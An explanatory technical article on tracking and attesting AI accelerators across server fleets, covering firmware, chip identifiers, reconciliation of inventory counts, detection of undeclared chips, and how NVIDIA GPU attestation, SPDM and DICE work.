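# Inventory and attestation of AI accelerators: tracking chips across clusters and why periodic audits miss problems

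## What an accelerator fleet contains and what has to be known about it

An AI accelerator is a chip used for the arithmetic of machine learning, such as an NVIDIA or AMD graphics processor (GPU) or a Google TPU. Organisations that train large AI models, or serve them to many users, run thousands of accelerators, some in their own buildings and some in other companies' clouds. An inventory is the record of every accelerator that an organisation holds or rents, including its identity, location, configuration and state. Attestation is a device's signed statement about its own identity and state, which someone else checks against expected values. It is the strongest available check on only some of the claims in an inventory.

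No accelerator works alone. What it can do, and what an outsider can find out about it, depends on the server around it.

### Inside one server

The DGX B200 server is a convenient example because NVIDIA publishes its parts list. It holds eight B200 GPUs with 1,440 GB of memory in total. Two Intel Xeon host processors run the operating system and send work to the GPUs. Two NVSwitch chips connect the GPUs so that data can pass between them without going through the host. Eight ConnectX-7 network cards connect the GPUs to other servers at up to 400 Gb/s each, and two more cards carry storage and management traffic.

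Each ConnectX-7 card serves one particular GPU, but the pairing can't be inferred from the labels. In NVIDIA's table, the first port belongs to GPU 7 and the last to GPU 0. An inventory that records only eight GPUs and eight network cards omits which card serves which GPU.

The server also contains a second, much smaller computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC). It has its own network socket and can monitor and control the server while the operating system is off. The DGX B200 has six power supplies and needs at least three to start; with fewer, only the BMC is available.

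Nearly all of these parts run firmware, the low-level software that is stored on a device and starts before the operating system uses the device. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* lists versions for about twenty kinds of component. Those on the motherboard side include the BMC, the BIOS that starts the host processors, the power supplies, the drives and the retimers, which are small chips that refresh electrical signals between other chips. Those on the GPU side include the GPUs, the NVSwitches and a separate management controller for the GPU tray. The same model of retimer has a different correct version on each side, 2.07.19 on one and 2.20.20 on the other, so a database with a single field for "retimer firmware" will raise false alarms or miss real faults. The ConnectX-7 cards are not in those tables because NVIDIA publishes their firmware separately.

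An administrator can change this firmware from the host operating system or through the BMC, according to NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide*. Updating through the BMC bypasses the operating system and any monitoring that runs there. A new version takes effect only when the component restarts. For some chips that means cutting power to the whole server, and until then the installed and running versions differ.

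AMD (2025) describes a different arrangement, a board on which each of eight Instinct MI355X accelerators connects directly to the other seven and has one more connection to the host. The board has no switch chips between accelerators to list, but any of the 28 direct links between them can fail.

### From rack to fleet

In some newer designs, the natural unit is the rack rather than the server. NVIDIA's DGX GB200 user guide (2025) describes a rack of compute trays, NVLink switch trays, power shelves and Ethernet switches. The compute trays, NVLink switches and power shelves each use their own firmware (NVIDIA, *GB200/GB300 Rack Firmware Update*). Moving a compute tray to another rack changes which accelerators it can reach at full speed, even if nothing inside the tray changes.

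A cluster is a group of servers or racks on a common high-speed network. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*, which describes the company's standard cluster, lists transceivers and cables as components alongside the servers. It also allows for customers who own the hardware but keep it in a commercial data centre, so the people with physical access to a chip may not work for the company that owns it.

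A fleet is all the accelerators an organisation has, across all its clusters. Even a small fleet can include several models. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) lists 26 accelerators of three models at two Austrian sites, with seven more on order. Only two of the three models can divide one physical chip among several tenants, so the number of GPUs that users see may differ from the number of chips.

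Later examples use an invented fleet of 1,024 servers with eight accelerators each, 8,192 in all:

| Accelerators | Servers | Number of accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper (the generation of the H100 and H200) | 512 | 4,096 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell (the generation of the B200) | 384 | 3,072 |
| AMD Instinct | 128 | 1,024 |

The fleet's size alone makes updating it a lot of work. Suppose the 384 Blackwell servers are all DGX B200s. By NVIDIA's timings, moving one server from release 26.03.1 to 26.07.1 takes about 96 minutes if the motherboard components are updated one after another, so updating all 384 servers one at a time would take nearly 26 days. Operators update many servers at once, but during any gradual rollout the fleet runs two legitimate releases, and the inventory has to allow for both.

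### The five questions

For every accelerator, an inventory has to answer five questions:

1. Which chip is it? The answer needs the individual device as well as the model, since thousands of chips share a model name.
2. Where is it? That means site, rack, server and slot.
3. What is it running? Firmware on the accelerator comes first, then the driver and the firmware on the parts around it.
4. What is it connected to? This covers the other accelerators, the host processor, the network card and the switches.
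5. What condition is it in? A chip may be healthy, slow, faulty or dead.

Knowing the right answer to one question is little help in answering the others. If a DGX B200 loses two of its six power feeds, it keeps running with all eight GPUs present, but the maximum power for each GPU falls from 1,000 W to 800 W. The first four answers are unchanged, yet the customer gets less computing than they would expect from the list.

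### Who asks, and what a wrong answer costs

The operator asks all five questions. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) describes the cloud provider's concern as whether the machines in its fleet run known-good firmware and hardware configurations. An operator with wrong answers leaves vulnerable firmware in place, sends jobs to broken machines and buys chips it already has.

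A tenant, who rents accelerators from an operator, faces more risks and has less information. According to Alpay and Alpay (2026), *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, the operator usually states a model name, a region and a price, and on many rented GPUs the tenant cannot read serial numbers, firmware state or the vendor's attestation reports. A dishonest operator could substitute another chip, move the job after the first check or misstate the location. The tenant would then overpay or break a promise to its own customers about where their data stays.

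A tenant that develops AI risks having its model stolen, because anyone who copies the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for AI laboratories, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for state-backed attackers with budgets of up to $1 billion. They want accelerators to prove their identity and configuration to remote parties, without relying on the host computer, before any sensitive data arrives.

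Insurers and auditors depend on an inventory list that someone else wrote. If the list is wrong, an insurer that covers 8,192 accelerators may pay for chips that never existed or that had left the building before a fire. An auditor may approve a balance sheet on which the same chips secure two loans.

Chip suppliers and governments care most about identity and location because of export controls. NVIDIA announced on 30 November 2026 that it will require "neocloud" providers (companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Customers use the tool to verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency. If chips turn up in a forbidden country, the supplier risks penalties and stricter rules, and the government faces a rival with computing power it was not supposed to get. The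 2026 paper *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses a registry that would follow each advanced chip from fabrication to destruction, much as inspectors account for nuclear material.

### Declared, observed and attested evidence

These parties can rely on three grades of evidence. Declared evidence is what a person or organisation has written down, such as an invoice, a spreadsheet or the region named in a contract. It is easy to collect, and for some facts, such as who owns a chip, it is the only evidence. The seven cards on order in Austria, for example, can only be declared, because no software can read a card that has not arrived. Declared evidence goes wrong more easily through neglect than through fraud, as when somebody replaces a faulty card at night and nobody updates the spreadsheet.

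Observed evidence is what software reads from the machine through the driver, the BMC or the network. It can reveal changes that nobody recorded in the inventory spreadsheet. But the reading passes through other software, and anyone who controls that software can alter it. Readings can also be incomplete without any tampering. Dell's *PowerEdge* support article on the H100 explains that the company's management controller, by design, does not list the GPU baseboard while the server is off. An inventory tool that treats unlisted hardware as absent will then report eight missing accelerators.

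A tenant who doubts the provider can also test the hardware. Alpay and Alpay wrote a program that times memory access from inside a rented job. The processing units fell into two groups of 66 on an H200 and two groups of 74 on a B200, but showed no grouping on an older V100. A provider that bills for a B200 and supplies a V100 would have to fake the B200's pattern. The test works without help from the provider or the chip maker, but it cannot check firmware, and Alpay and Alpay consider vendor attestation the stronger method where the hardware supports it.

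The device signs attested evidence with a key that stays inside it. Someone who controls the host can block or delay the message but cannot change it without invalidating the signature. But this evidence covers little. Spina and colleagues list the contents of a GPU's signed report as the model, the firmware version, the driver version and whether the chip's confidential mode is on. These details provide much of what has to be known about which chip it is and what it is running. Its location, connections and condition are known mainly through observation and declaration.

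### How attestation works

*RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the standard vocabulary for attestation. The attester is the device that produces evidence about itself, and the verifier checks that evidence. The relying party uses the verifier's result to make a decision. The reference value provider, usually the manufacturer, supplies the values that a good device should report.

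Suppose an AI developer rents a Blackwell server from the example fleet and stores its model there in encrypted form. The decryption key stays on the developer's own key server, which is the relying party. Taking one GPU as the attester, the exchange runs as follows:

1. The verifier generates a nonce, a random number for this request only, and the key server passes it to the rented machine.
2. The GPU signs the nonce together with its measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of its firmware.
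3. The key server forwards the signed evidence to the verifier. The verifier confirms that the signature belongs to a genuine NVIDIA device, that the nonce is the one it generated and that the measurements match NVIDIA's reference values.
4. The verifier returns a signed result. The key server applies the developer's own rules to it and releases the key or refuses.

The last step is separate because a sound device may still be unsuitable for the job. For example, the developer might require newer firmware than the verifier does.

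The nonce prevents replay. Without it, a dishonest operator could save a good answer on Monday, load altered firmware on Tuesday and send Monday's answer again. The nonce shows that the GPU signed after the request went out, but not when the measurements were taken. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a device may have recorded the values long before it signs them, for example when it started. Spina and colleagues see the same gap in most current practice, where a machine passes at start-up and an intruder can load unauthorised code afterwards undetected. Repeating the request helps only if the device also measures again.

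Releasing the key creates another problem, because the operator's software could read it from the server's memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area meant to keep the operator from reading or changing its contents. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran one across an Intel host and eight B200s. On such a machine, the relying party needs signed reports from both the host processor and the GPU. Spina and colleagues require a report from every GPU, and the whole server fails if any one of them does. Asad and Grunseid found that the protection reduced throughput by about 1 to 3% when they ran models on a well-configured system, and by 10 to 13% when they trained on eight GPUs. They did not test whether the protection holds. Thiergart and colleagues note that Blackwell's memory isolation depends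 on the host processor's TEE, and that commercial designs do not claim to resist physical attack. The developer therefore still has to trust Intel and anyone with physical access to the inside of the server.

Even a perfect attestation result can't establish that a chip belongs to the fleet without an inventory. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that checks laptops before letting them onto its network and wants to admit the laptops it owns, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. Similarly, a valid signature shows that a chip is a genuine B200 with approved firmware, but to know that it is one of the fleet's 3,072 Blackwell accelerators, the verifier needs a list of their identities that somebody has already compiled.

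## Listing every accelerator across vendors, clusters and clouds

The information needed to list accelerators is usually scattered. Red Hat's *Automated GPU Inventory & Live Visibility*, a planning ticket from its AI platform group, describes GPU information spread across spreadsheets, cloud consoles, clusters, billing systems and the memories of individual staff. Managers there could not reliably find out which GPUs existed, who owned them or where they ran. The ticket calls for automatic collection, with no figure more than an hour old. Automation keeps the data current, but every automatic source leaves out some chips, so the list has to draw on several.

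### Where the entries come from

Purchase and receiving records can cover a chip before anyone switches it on, but they tend to lack detail, since an invoice for servers often lists the servers' serial numbers and not those of the accelerators inside. The best time to add the missing detail is at delivery. NVIDIA's *Delivering Lifecycle Control for AI Infrastructure at Scale* describes a receiving step for the DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer, that captures serial numbers and a snapshot of the hardware as it arrived. When the machine is retired, a factory reset produces a certificate that records the method and time. Large servers also need a retirement record, because without one, chips that the owner has sold or scrapped stay on the list.

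For running machines, a host agent supplies more detail. This small program runs on the server's operating system and queries the chip maker's management library for the devices present. NVIDIA's library, documented in *Device Queries*, returns the number of GPUs and each one's serial number, firmware versions and address. AMD's library is similar. One call, documented in *ASIC & Board Static Information*, returns the product name, several model codes and the serial number, on a physical server or inside a virtual machine.

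The agent reports nothing when the server is off or the operating system has crashed, and it can undercount even on a healthy server. A GPU may have "fallen off the bus", NVIDIA's term for one that the host can no longer reach, and the library then returns an error instead of a serial number. NVIDIA's own count includes GPUs that the agent lacks permission to open, so an agent that counts only the ones it opened will undercount. The host agent also stops listing a GPU when the operator passes the whole chip through to a virtual machine, because the host's driver releases it. An agent inside the virtual machine could report the GPU, but the tenant who controls that machine may not want the operator's software there.

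Inventory tools can query the baseboard management controller (BMC) even when the operating system is not responding. Most do so over Redfish, a standard interface from the industry body DMTF. In Lenovo's *GET*, a reference page on GPU properties, the example reply contains a GPU's serial number, part number and firmware version. But DMTF's definition of a processor entry requires only the name out of three identifying fields, leaving the serial number and the UUID (a long, unique identifier) optional. An example in NVIDIA's *System Processor*, for a BlueField network card with its own processors, lists the serial number as "Unspecified Serial Number". That card's BMC stores processor details from the last start-up, and NVIDIA warns that a factory reset of the BMC may erase them until the next start-up.

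Redfish can also inflate a count, because DMTF allows a controller to describe an empty slot as a processor with the status "absent". A tool that counts entries without reading the status will count empty slots as chips. Dell's controller undercounts when the server is off.

The scheduler, which assigns jobs to machines, is the source that most users know. The two common ones are Kubernetes, which runs packaged programs called containers, and Slurm, which comes from scientific computing. In Kubernetes, a small program on each server reports the server's GPU count, and the cluster publishes both the total and the number fit for jobs. In Slurm, an administrator normally writes the number into a configuration file, so the count is declared evidence even though it comes from a live system. Both schedulers mainly track hardware that can take jobs, so they often omit spares and servers under repair.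 Their standard totals don't include serial numbers.

For rented accelerators, the cloud provider's interface may be the only thing to query. It lists each instance (a rented virtual or physical machine) with its type and region, and the type implies how many accelerators it has. The identifier belongs to the rental, not the chip, so if a customer stops an instance and starts it again, the provider may put it on different hardware under the same identifier. An instance that starts and ends between two queries is missing from both, but it does appear on the bill. The bill is also the best way to find accounts that a team opened without telling anyone, because a query covers only the accounts somebody remembered to include.

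Only a physical count with a scanner covers spare accelerators stored in boxes, but it is slow, and customers can't do one in a cloud provider's building. The people counting also often scan the label on the outside of a server and assume it holds eight accelerators. To check, they have to open the server or compare the label with a recent reading from its baseboard management controller (BMC).

### Identifiers, and why a slot is not one

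These sources can be combined only if they use the same identifier for each chip. NVIDIA's board serial number is the most useful link because the number that software reads matches the tag on the board, which connects the host agent's records to the packing list and the scanner's records. However, some boards carry more than one GPU, and the serial number identifies only the board. The UUID identifies the individual GPU and never changes, but NVIDIA does not print it on the board, so no one can check it by eye. An inventory needs both identifiers, and someone has to pair them while the chip is running. The Linux kernel documentation lists a similar pair for AMD's driver, a board serial number and a separate unique ID.

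Software also refers to chips by where they are. The bus address gives a device's position on PCIe, the connection between the host processor and its devices. The index is simply the order in which the driver found them: GPU 0, GPU 1 and so on. NVIDIA's command-line manual advises against relying on the index, because the order can change, and recommends the UUID or the bus address. That is good advice for a script that has to reach a particular GPU today. It is poor advice for an inventory, for which the bus address has the wrong properties:

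| Identifier | After a move to another server | After a reinstall of the operating system | After a repair swap in the same slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board serial number | Same | Same | New |
| Device UUID | Same | Same | New |
| Bus address | Usually new | Usually the same | Usually the same |
| Software index | May change | May change | Usually the same |

If a technician replaces GPU 3 in a Hopper server, an inventory that identifies chips by slot shows no change. It attributes the old chip's error history and warranty date to the new one, and someone can take the old chip anywhere without leaving a gap in the list.

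HPE's *Hardware State Manager API v2* describes how the inventory software for HPE's Cray supercomputers avoids this by keeping two linked lists. One is organised by location and the other by replaceable part, with details that stay the same wherever the part goes. When a part is removed, its location stays in the system with the status "Empty". The software also assigns that status when somebody disables the location's management endpoint, so an "Empty" location should be checked before anyone concludes that the hardware has gone.

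Labels that people add may not stay with a chip. Owners of an NVIDIA DGX Spark can write an asset tag into the machine's start-up firmware, where it survives reinstalling the operating system, but the tag identifies the computer and would not move with a chip taken out of it. On Blackwell and newer GPUs, an administrator can store a hostname on the GPU itself, but a GPU reset or driver reload erases it.

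NVIDIA's command-line tool prints "N/A" for any field a device does not support. If the database treats serial numbers as unique keys, it will merge every chip whose serial number reads "N/A" or "Unspecified Serial Number" into one entry. The import program should treat these values as blank and use the UUID instead.

### One chip that looks like seven

Dividing chips up causes the opposite error. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature can split one large GPU into as many as seven isolated partitions, each with its own UUID that lasts only as long as the partition does. An AMD GPU can appear as several virtual functions so that several virtual machines can share it. AMD's command-line tool accepts a UUID or a bus address for each virtual function as well as for the physical GPU. All of these look like separate devices to a program that collects unique identifiers.

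If the operator of the example fleet splits each of the 16 GPUs in two Hopper servers into seven partitions, Kubernetes may advertise them as 112 GPUs. That raises the scheduler count from the correct 8,120 to 8,216, which is 24 more accelerators than the company has ever bought. If more accelerators had been missing across the fleet, the inflated count might have been close to the invoice total, and nobody would have investigated.

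The remedy is to give every partition or virtual GPU a field for its parent chip and count only the parents. DMTF's processor definition helps because it lists "Partition" as a separate type from "GPU" and "Accelerator". Inside a virtual machine, the parent may be impossible to find. For example, AMD's library does not offer its PCIe call in a virtual machine with several virtual functions, so an agent there can't use that call to look up the address. A tenant who can't identify the parent should record a rented share of an unknown chip and leave it out of the chip total.

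Google uses "slice" differently, to mean a group of connected TPU chips that a customer rents together. Counting each TPU slice as one chip therefore makes the total too low, whereas counting each MIG partition as one makes it too high.

### A record that fits every vendor

Because the vendors differ so much, a common record should be small. Some fields depend on the organisation and not on the chip: its own asset number, the owner or the rental contract, the site, rack, server and slot if known, and the current status. The remaining fields come from the hardware or the provider, and not all of them have equivalents:

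| Field | NVIDIA GPU | AMD GPU | Google TPU rented through Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Product name | Product name | Accelerator type |
| Physical identity | Board serial number and UUID | Serial number and unique ID | None for the customer; the provider's resource name instead |
| Address | Bus address | Bus address | Zone and resource name |
| Firmware | Video BIOS and other versions | Video BIOS and other versions | Runtime software version only |
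| Parent chip | For MIG partitions and virtual GPUs | For partitions and virtual functions | Not applicable |

For accelerators from other makers, the operator can fall back on Redfish for servers it owns and the provider's interface for servers it rents.

The firmware row holds text that only makes sense within one vendor. Comparing an NVIDIA version with an AMD version doesn't show which is newer, and a TPU customer's runtime version describes software above the chip, not its firmware. Partition settings and NVLink network membership have no general equivalent either. These fields belong in a vendor-specific part of the record, where a blank will not look like a fault. The common part can also hold cross-references. AMD's library maps one GPU to five identifiers that different layers of software use for it, and storing that map makes it easier to tell later whether a log entry about "card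 2" refers to the chip with the failing memory.

The inventory should record each value's source, collection time and grade of evidence (declared, observed or attested). Otherwise, a serial number somebody typed in two years ago looks the same as one the chip returned this morning.

### Reconciling three counts

Suppose the operator of the example fleet adds up its lists. The invoices show 8,192 accelerators, the host agents report 8,141 and the scheduler has 8,120, with each divided GPU counted once. The differences of 51 and 21 can understate the number of mismatches, because a chip that left and a chip that arrived cancel out, so the operator compares serial numbers.

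The agents report 8,133 of the 8,192 serial numbers in the purchasing department's records, plus eight that are not in those records. All eight are in one Blackwell server, where the manufacturer replaced the whole GPU tray under warranty and sent no invoice because there was nothing to pay. The old tray's chips account for eight of the 59 missing serial numbers. The operator retires those entries and adds the new ones, which leaves 51 chips unaccounted for.

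Sixteen of the chips are in two servers that no longer start, and another 16 are in two servers switched off as spares. Twelve chips in otherwise working servers have open repair tickets, and seven have no explanation.

The scheduler doesn't report serial numbers, so the operator compares the scheduler's chip count for each server with the agents' count. Two servers are running but held in reserve as replacements, so their 16 chips are deliberately left out of the scheduler. Kubernetes has marked four GPUs as unhealthy and stopped offering them to jobs. These 20 chips account for all but one of those missing from the scheduler's count.

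| Reason | On invoices but missing from the agents' reports | In the agents' reports but missing from the scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs | 12 | 4 |
| Spares | 16 | 16 |
| Dead hosts | 16 | 0 |
| Unexplained | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 51 | 21 |

The single chip in the right-hand column is there because someone set a server's GPU count to seven in Slurm during an old repair and never changed it back. Of the seven chips in the left-hand column, the BMCs still list five under the expected serial numbers. Three of those five are passed through to tenants' virtual machines, and the other two no longer appear on the PCIe bus, though no one opened a ticket. The BMCs give no usable serial number for the remaining two chips, so a technician opens the servers and finds one chip in place and one empty slot.

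A chip that can't be found should stay in the inventory with the status "missing" until someone finds it or a record of its removal. Deleting the entry would make the totals agree, but it would also destroy the only evidence that the chip is missing.

The explained rows can also be wrong. It is easy to label a chip "spare" when nobody can locate it, and if the server is switched off, the label relies on what someone has said. The operator should match each spare to a tag that a person has read, or occasionally start the server so the agent can report.

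### Chips that nobody reports

Every accelerator in that exercise was on at least one list. Suppose an operator has 200 more that it doesn't disclose. Each of the 8,141 running chips could return a valid signed report, and the total would still be wrong. If the device certificate is sound, a signed report proves that the chip behind it exists, but it can't rule out other chips, so the operator can omit the 200 without forging anything.

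A lender is mainly concerned about listed chips that don't exist, and signed reports address that concern well. A government that wants to know how much computing power a company has is more concerned about chips that exist but aren't listed, and signed reports give it only a minimum. Evidence about the maximum has to come from something a hidden chip affects whether or not it reports.

Purchase records are one such source, especially the seller's. A buyer can withhold its own invoices, but a manufacturer's shipping list, with serial numbers, shows which chips the buyer should be able to account for. The list will not include chips bought second-hand, through an intermediary or from another manufacturer.

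Power use is harder to hide but is a much less precise measure. The fleet's 3,072 Blackwell accelerators can draw about 3.07 MW at their full 1,000 W each. An inspector also has to estimate what the processors, network equipment and cooling use. If the estimate and the meter together leave an uncertainty of 5% of the accelerators' share, or about 154 kW, that is enough to run some 154 undeclared B200s at full power, or more at partial load. Chips that are switched off draw nothing. Power readings might therefore reveal an undeclared hall but are unlikely to reveal a few undeclared servers.

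A physical count finds chips that are switched off, as long as the inspectors can enter every room and open every server. It misses chips in buildings that nobody told the inspectors about, and checking the locations of known chips doesn't reveal unknown ones.

The three methods work better together because each has to be evaded differently. To escape all three, an operator has to buy accelerators outside the recorded channels, keep the extra load within the meter's margin and hide the hardware from the people doing the count. Even together, the methods don't prove that the list is complete, so an auditor should distrust an unqualified claim that it is. A careful operator can make a narrower claim, such as that the list includes every accelerator that named suppliers shipped to it and every one counted at named sites on a given date.

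### What the chips are running

A complete list of chips doesn't show which models and programs are using them. Application teams change those without consulting the people who run the hardware, and the labels on container images (the packaged programs that Kubernetes runs) can be misleading. NVIDIA's *Validating GPU Platforms with Runtime AI Inventory* (2026) notes that two servers can run different code under the same "latest" label.

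That article, from November 2026, announced a link between two open-source tools. NVIDIA's AI Cluster Runtime, which handles the platform, packages tested combinations of drivers, operating system settings and Kubernetes components as "recipes". According to NVIDIA's *CLI Reference*, it can also take a snapshot of a cluster that includes the GPU driver version, MIG settings and hardware details. A validation step then compares the recipe's requirements with the snapshot. This inventory data is useful for describing what the cluster offers, but it doesn't show how people use it.

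Google's k8s-aibom watches a Kubernetes cluster for AI workloads. For each one it recognises, it writes an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of components such as the model, the software that serves it and the container image. The tool looks for known patterns in image names, environment variables and command-line arguments, and gives each finding a confidence level (Messenger, 2026, *Securing the AI supply chain on GKE*). A model name that a developer typed into the start command counts as "declared", while a match on a container image's name counts as "inferred". If the tool detects AI software but can't establish which model or version it is, it marks the workload "unresolved" for someone to review.

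NVIDIA reports that, in a small test, the tool made about four requests a minute to the cluster's control interface and used an average of 0.0022 of a processor core and 28 to 34 MiB of memory. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Adds AI Workload Inventories to Two H100 Kubernetes Recipes* (2026) reports that the test lasted 15 minutes and ran on servers without GPUs, while the GPU jobs were waiting to start. The test therefore shows that the tool uses few resources when little is changing, but not how it behaves on a cluster of 1,024 servers with jobs starting and stopping all day, or whether it affects the models' speed.

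The tool lists only supported kinds of workload that carry a recognised sign of AI, and only in the namespaces (subdivisions of a cluster) that administrators select. It misses jobs that run under Slurm or that someone starts directly on a server, because they don't pass through Kubernetes. EconoTimes adds that the tool can write a record before the workload starts, so a record does not prove that anything ran.

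Messenger presents the tool as an answer to "shadow AI", the workloads that developers deploy without registering them, and promises auditors "an unassailable chain of trust". The first claim is reasonable for careless developers, but someone who wants to stay off the list can rename the image and keep the model's name out of the start command. The second claim goes too far, because much of each record comes from the workload's own configuration, which may be false. The tool refuses to overwrite records it has already sent to Google's cloud storage, which protects them from later editing but also preserves any false descriptions.

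The two tools do not yet compare a recipe's planned setup with the workloads that k8s-aibom finds. EconoTimes says NVIDIA has described this comparison as a later step. Until then, the operator has to trace each workload to the server it ran on, and that server to the serial numbers in the inventory. The operator will also have to turn on k8s-aibom in most places, because AI Cluster Runtime includes it by default in only two recipes, both for running models on H100s in Google's Kubernetes service. In the example fleet, neither the Blackwell nor the AMD servers would have it unless somebody added it.

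## Proving which chip it is and what firmware it runs

Most serial numbers and firmware versions in an inventory are observed evidence. Attestation can back them with signed evidence, but only for accelerators whose makers support it.

NVIDIA documents its attestation tools but keeps most of the firmware behind them closed. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the sequence on an H100 by reading the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver and intercepting the traffic between NVIDIA's software and the chip.

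### From the fused key to the verdict

NVIDIA first burns a unique device identity key into fuses on the chip at the factory. Nobody can rewrite the key, and only one security processor inside the GPU can read it. NVIDIA also issues a certificate, a signed document that ties the matching public key to a genuine NVIDIA GPU.

When the server starts, each stage of the GPU's firmware has to pass a signature check before it runs. The read-only start-up code in the GPU's first controller checks that controller's firmware, and on boards with a separate security chip, that chip checks it first. The driver on the host then supplies the firmware for the processor that manages the GPU, so a driver update changes what the GPU runs even if the video BIOS (VBIOS), the firmware stored with the GPU, stays the same.

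During this start-up, the GPU derives a second key pair, the attestation key, from its fused secret and measurements of specific firmware, so different firmware produces a different key. The GPU signs a certificate for the attestation key with its identity key, and signs its reports with the attestation key.

The verifier then works through these steps:

1. It collects five certificates. The GPU supplies those for the attestation key and the device identity. The driver supplies the other three, which belong to NVIDIA's provisioning authority, the GPU model and NVIDIA's root. A compromised driver could supply a false root, so the verifier uses its own copy instead.
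2. It checks the signatures up to the root and asks an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
3. It sends a nonce and receives the signed report. The report holds 64 measurement records, each with a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A separate block identifies the driver and VBIOS versions.
4. It checks the report's signature and nonce. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which defines each field of a verdict, it also checks that the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the report.
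5. It fetches NVIDIA's manifests for those driver and VBIOS versions. A manifest is a signed file of reference values with its own certificate chain, which the verifier also checks.
6. It compares each measurement with the values that the manifests allow.

A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state. In confidential mode, which protects the GPU's memory from the machine's operator, a GPU that passes the check still won't accept jobs until the user or the control software sets it to "ready", according to NVIDIA's guide to the attestation software.

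### A shortened report and its verdict

The raw evidence is mostly unreadable. The example in NVIDIA's *Getting Started*, a guide to collecting evidence from Blackwell GPUs, looks like this when shortened:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | BLACKWELL | The GPU's generation |
| Nonce | 89671DA1…81CB131A | The random number sent with the request |
| Evidence | EeAB… | The signed report, encoded as text |
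| Certificate | LS0tLS1C… | The certificate chain, encoded as text |
| Result code | 0 | The tool collected the evidence |

The result code of 0 in the last line comes before anyone has checked a certificate or a measurement, so a script that treats it as a pass would accept a GPU with altered firmware.

The verdict comes from the verifier. Intel (2026) publishes a sample for Intel Trust Authority, its verification service, in which one of two Blackwell GPUs fails:

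| Check | GPU-0 | GPU-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Device identifier | 8372…1204 | 3129…8465 |
| Model | GB100 | GB100 |
| Certificate valid and not revoked | Yes | Yes |
| Signature and nonce correct | Yes | Yes |
| Firmware identifier matches certificate | Yes | Yes |
| Secure boot | On | On |
| Debugging | Disabled | Disabled |
| Driver manifest matches version | Yes | No |
| VBIOS manifest matches version | Yes | No |
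| Measurements | success | comparison-fail |

The overall result is false. GPU-1 is still a genuine chip with a valid signature, and the failure concerns only what it runs. (The sample is probably invented. Both GPUs list the same driver and VBIOS versions, so they should match the same manifests.)

A measurement mismatch can occur without tampering. On certain Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA's diagnostics can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel, which changes the measurements. NVIDIA warns that drivers older than r550.127.05 don't recognise the change, so attestation can fail.

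The wording of these verdicts varies. NVIDIA's current definition gives the measurement result as "success" or "fail", while Intel's sample has "comparison-fail". A rule that rejects only "fail" would let GPU-1 through, so requiring "success" is safer.

The operator also has to match the verdict to the inventory. NVIDIA's current list of fields includes a device identifier but not the board serial number or UUID, although an older version of the format included the UUID. The operator therefore has to record the device identifier next to the serial number, preferably when the chip arrives.

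Attestation can also miss GPUs that the operator leaves out. One request to Intel's service can cover up to eight GPUs, and the overall result summarises only the GPUs in that request. If the operator sends evidence from only seven of eight GPUs, the result can still be true. Intel's sample rules test every GPU in the request but don't check how many there are or compare their identifiers with a list, so an inventory system should add both checks.

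### The standards underneath: SPDM and DICE

One of the two standards that describe most of this process is DMTF's Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), which defines the messages one component uses to check another. The requester asks for the device's certificates, sends a nonce and asks for signed measurements. The two sides can also agree on keys for an encrypted session. In confidential mode, the NVIDIA driver and the GPU derive all their communication keys from such a session.

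SPDM does not specify how much of its firmware a device must measure, so two devices can follow the standard while their reports cover very different amounts of code. SPDM support on a data sheet therefore doesn't show how much firmware the device measures. The standard is also useful beyond GPUs. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists support in several network products, including the ConnectX-7 cards in a DGX B200.

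The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), from an industry body called the Trusted Computing Group, concerns how a device creates its keys. The device starts with a unique secret, S₀. Before it runs the first piece of replaceable firmware, it hashes that firmware and combines the hash with the secret through a one-way function F:

S₁ = F(S₀, hash of firmware 1)

The first firmware receives S₁ but never S₀. It treats the next piece in the same way:

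S₂ = F(S₁, hash of firmware 2)

Each layer derives its keys from its own secret, so a change to one layer changes the keys of every layer after it. The H100's attestation key follows the same pattern.

This design helps an operator recover from an attack. Suppose an intruder exploits a bug in firmware 2 and steals S₂. The operator installs a corrected version, which has a different hash, so the device derives a new secret that the intruder can't calculate without S₁. If the device only reported its version number, the compromised firmware could falsely report that the update had taken place. With DICE, only a device that started the corrected firmware can sign with the new key. The protection fails if the intruder has also compromised an earlier layer or extracted S₀.

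In slides on device attestation, Gupta (2025) combines the two standards into a routine for every device attached to a server. The server collects measurements after a cold start or a firmware update, then uses SPDM to verify each certificate chain back to a trusted root.

### What each vendor documents

NVIDIA's development kit can collect evidence from Hopper and later GPUs, according to NVIDIA's *Groups*. NVIDIA's *Compatibility* lists driver R575 or later as the requirement for confidential mode on Blackwell, except on the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, which needs R580 or later.

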